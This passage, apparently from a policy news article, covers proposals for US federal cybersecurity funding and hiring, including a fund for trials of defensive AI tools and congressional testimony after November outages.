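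Other proposals concern funding and staffing. At a panel on December 2, Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the incoming Democratic majority would try to reverse agency cuts and speed up the hiring of cybersecurity staff, MeriTalk reported. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer of the Energy Department, called for a fund that would quickly pay for small trials of defensive AI. Such a fund could help agencies learn which tools work, a question the OMB meeting in March did not settle. It would help less at an agency that doesn't know what machines it has, and Campione also told agencies to focus on the basics.

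Nick Leiserson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology made a broader appeal to two House Oversight subcommittees in early December. In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to argue that Congress needs to "shore up our institutions."

The November outages may make that easier. Bergin said members of Congress feel pressure to respond after people spent a weekend sleeping in airports. But she also said security has long been underfunded because politicians like to show voters what they have paid for, which is hard to do with a software license.
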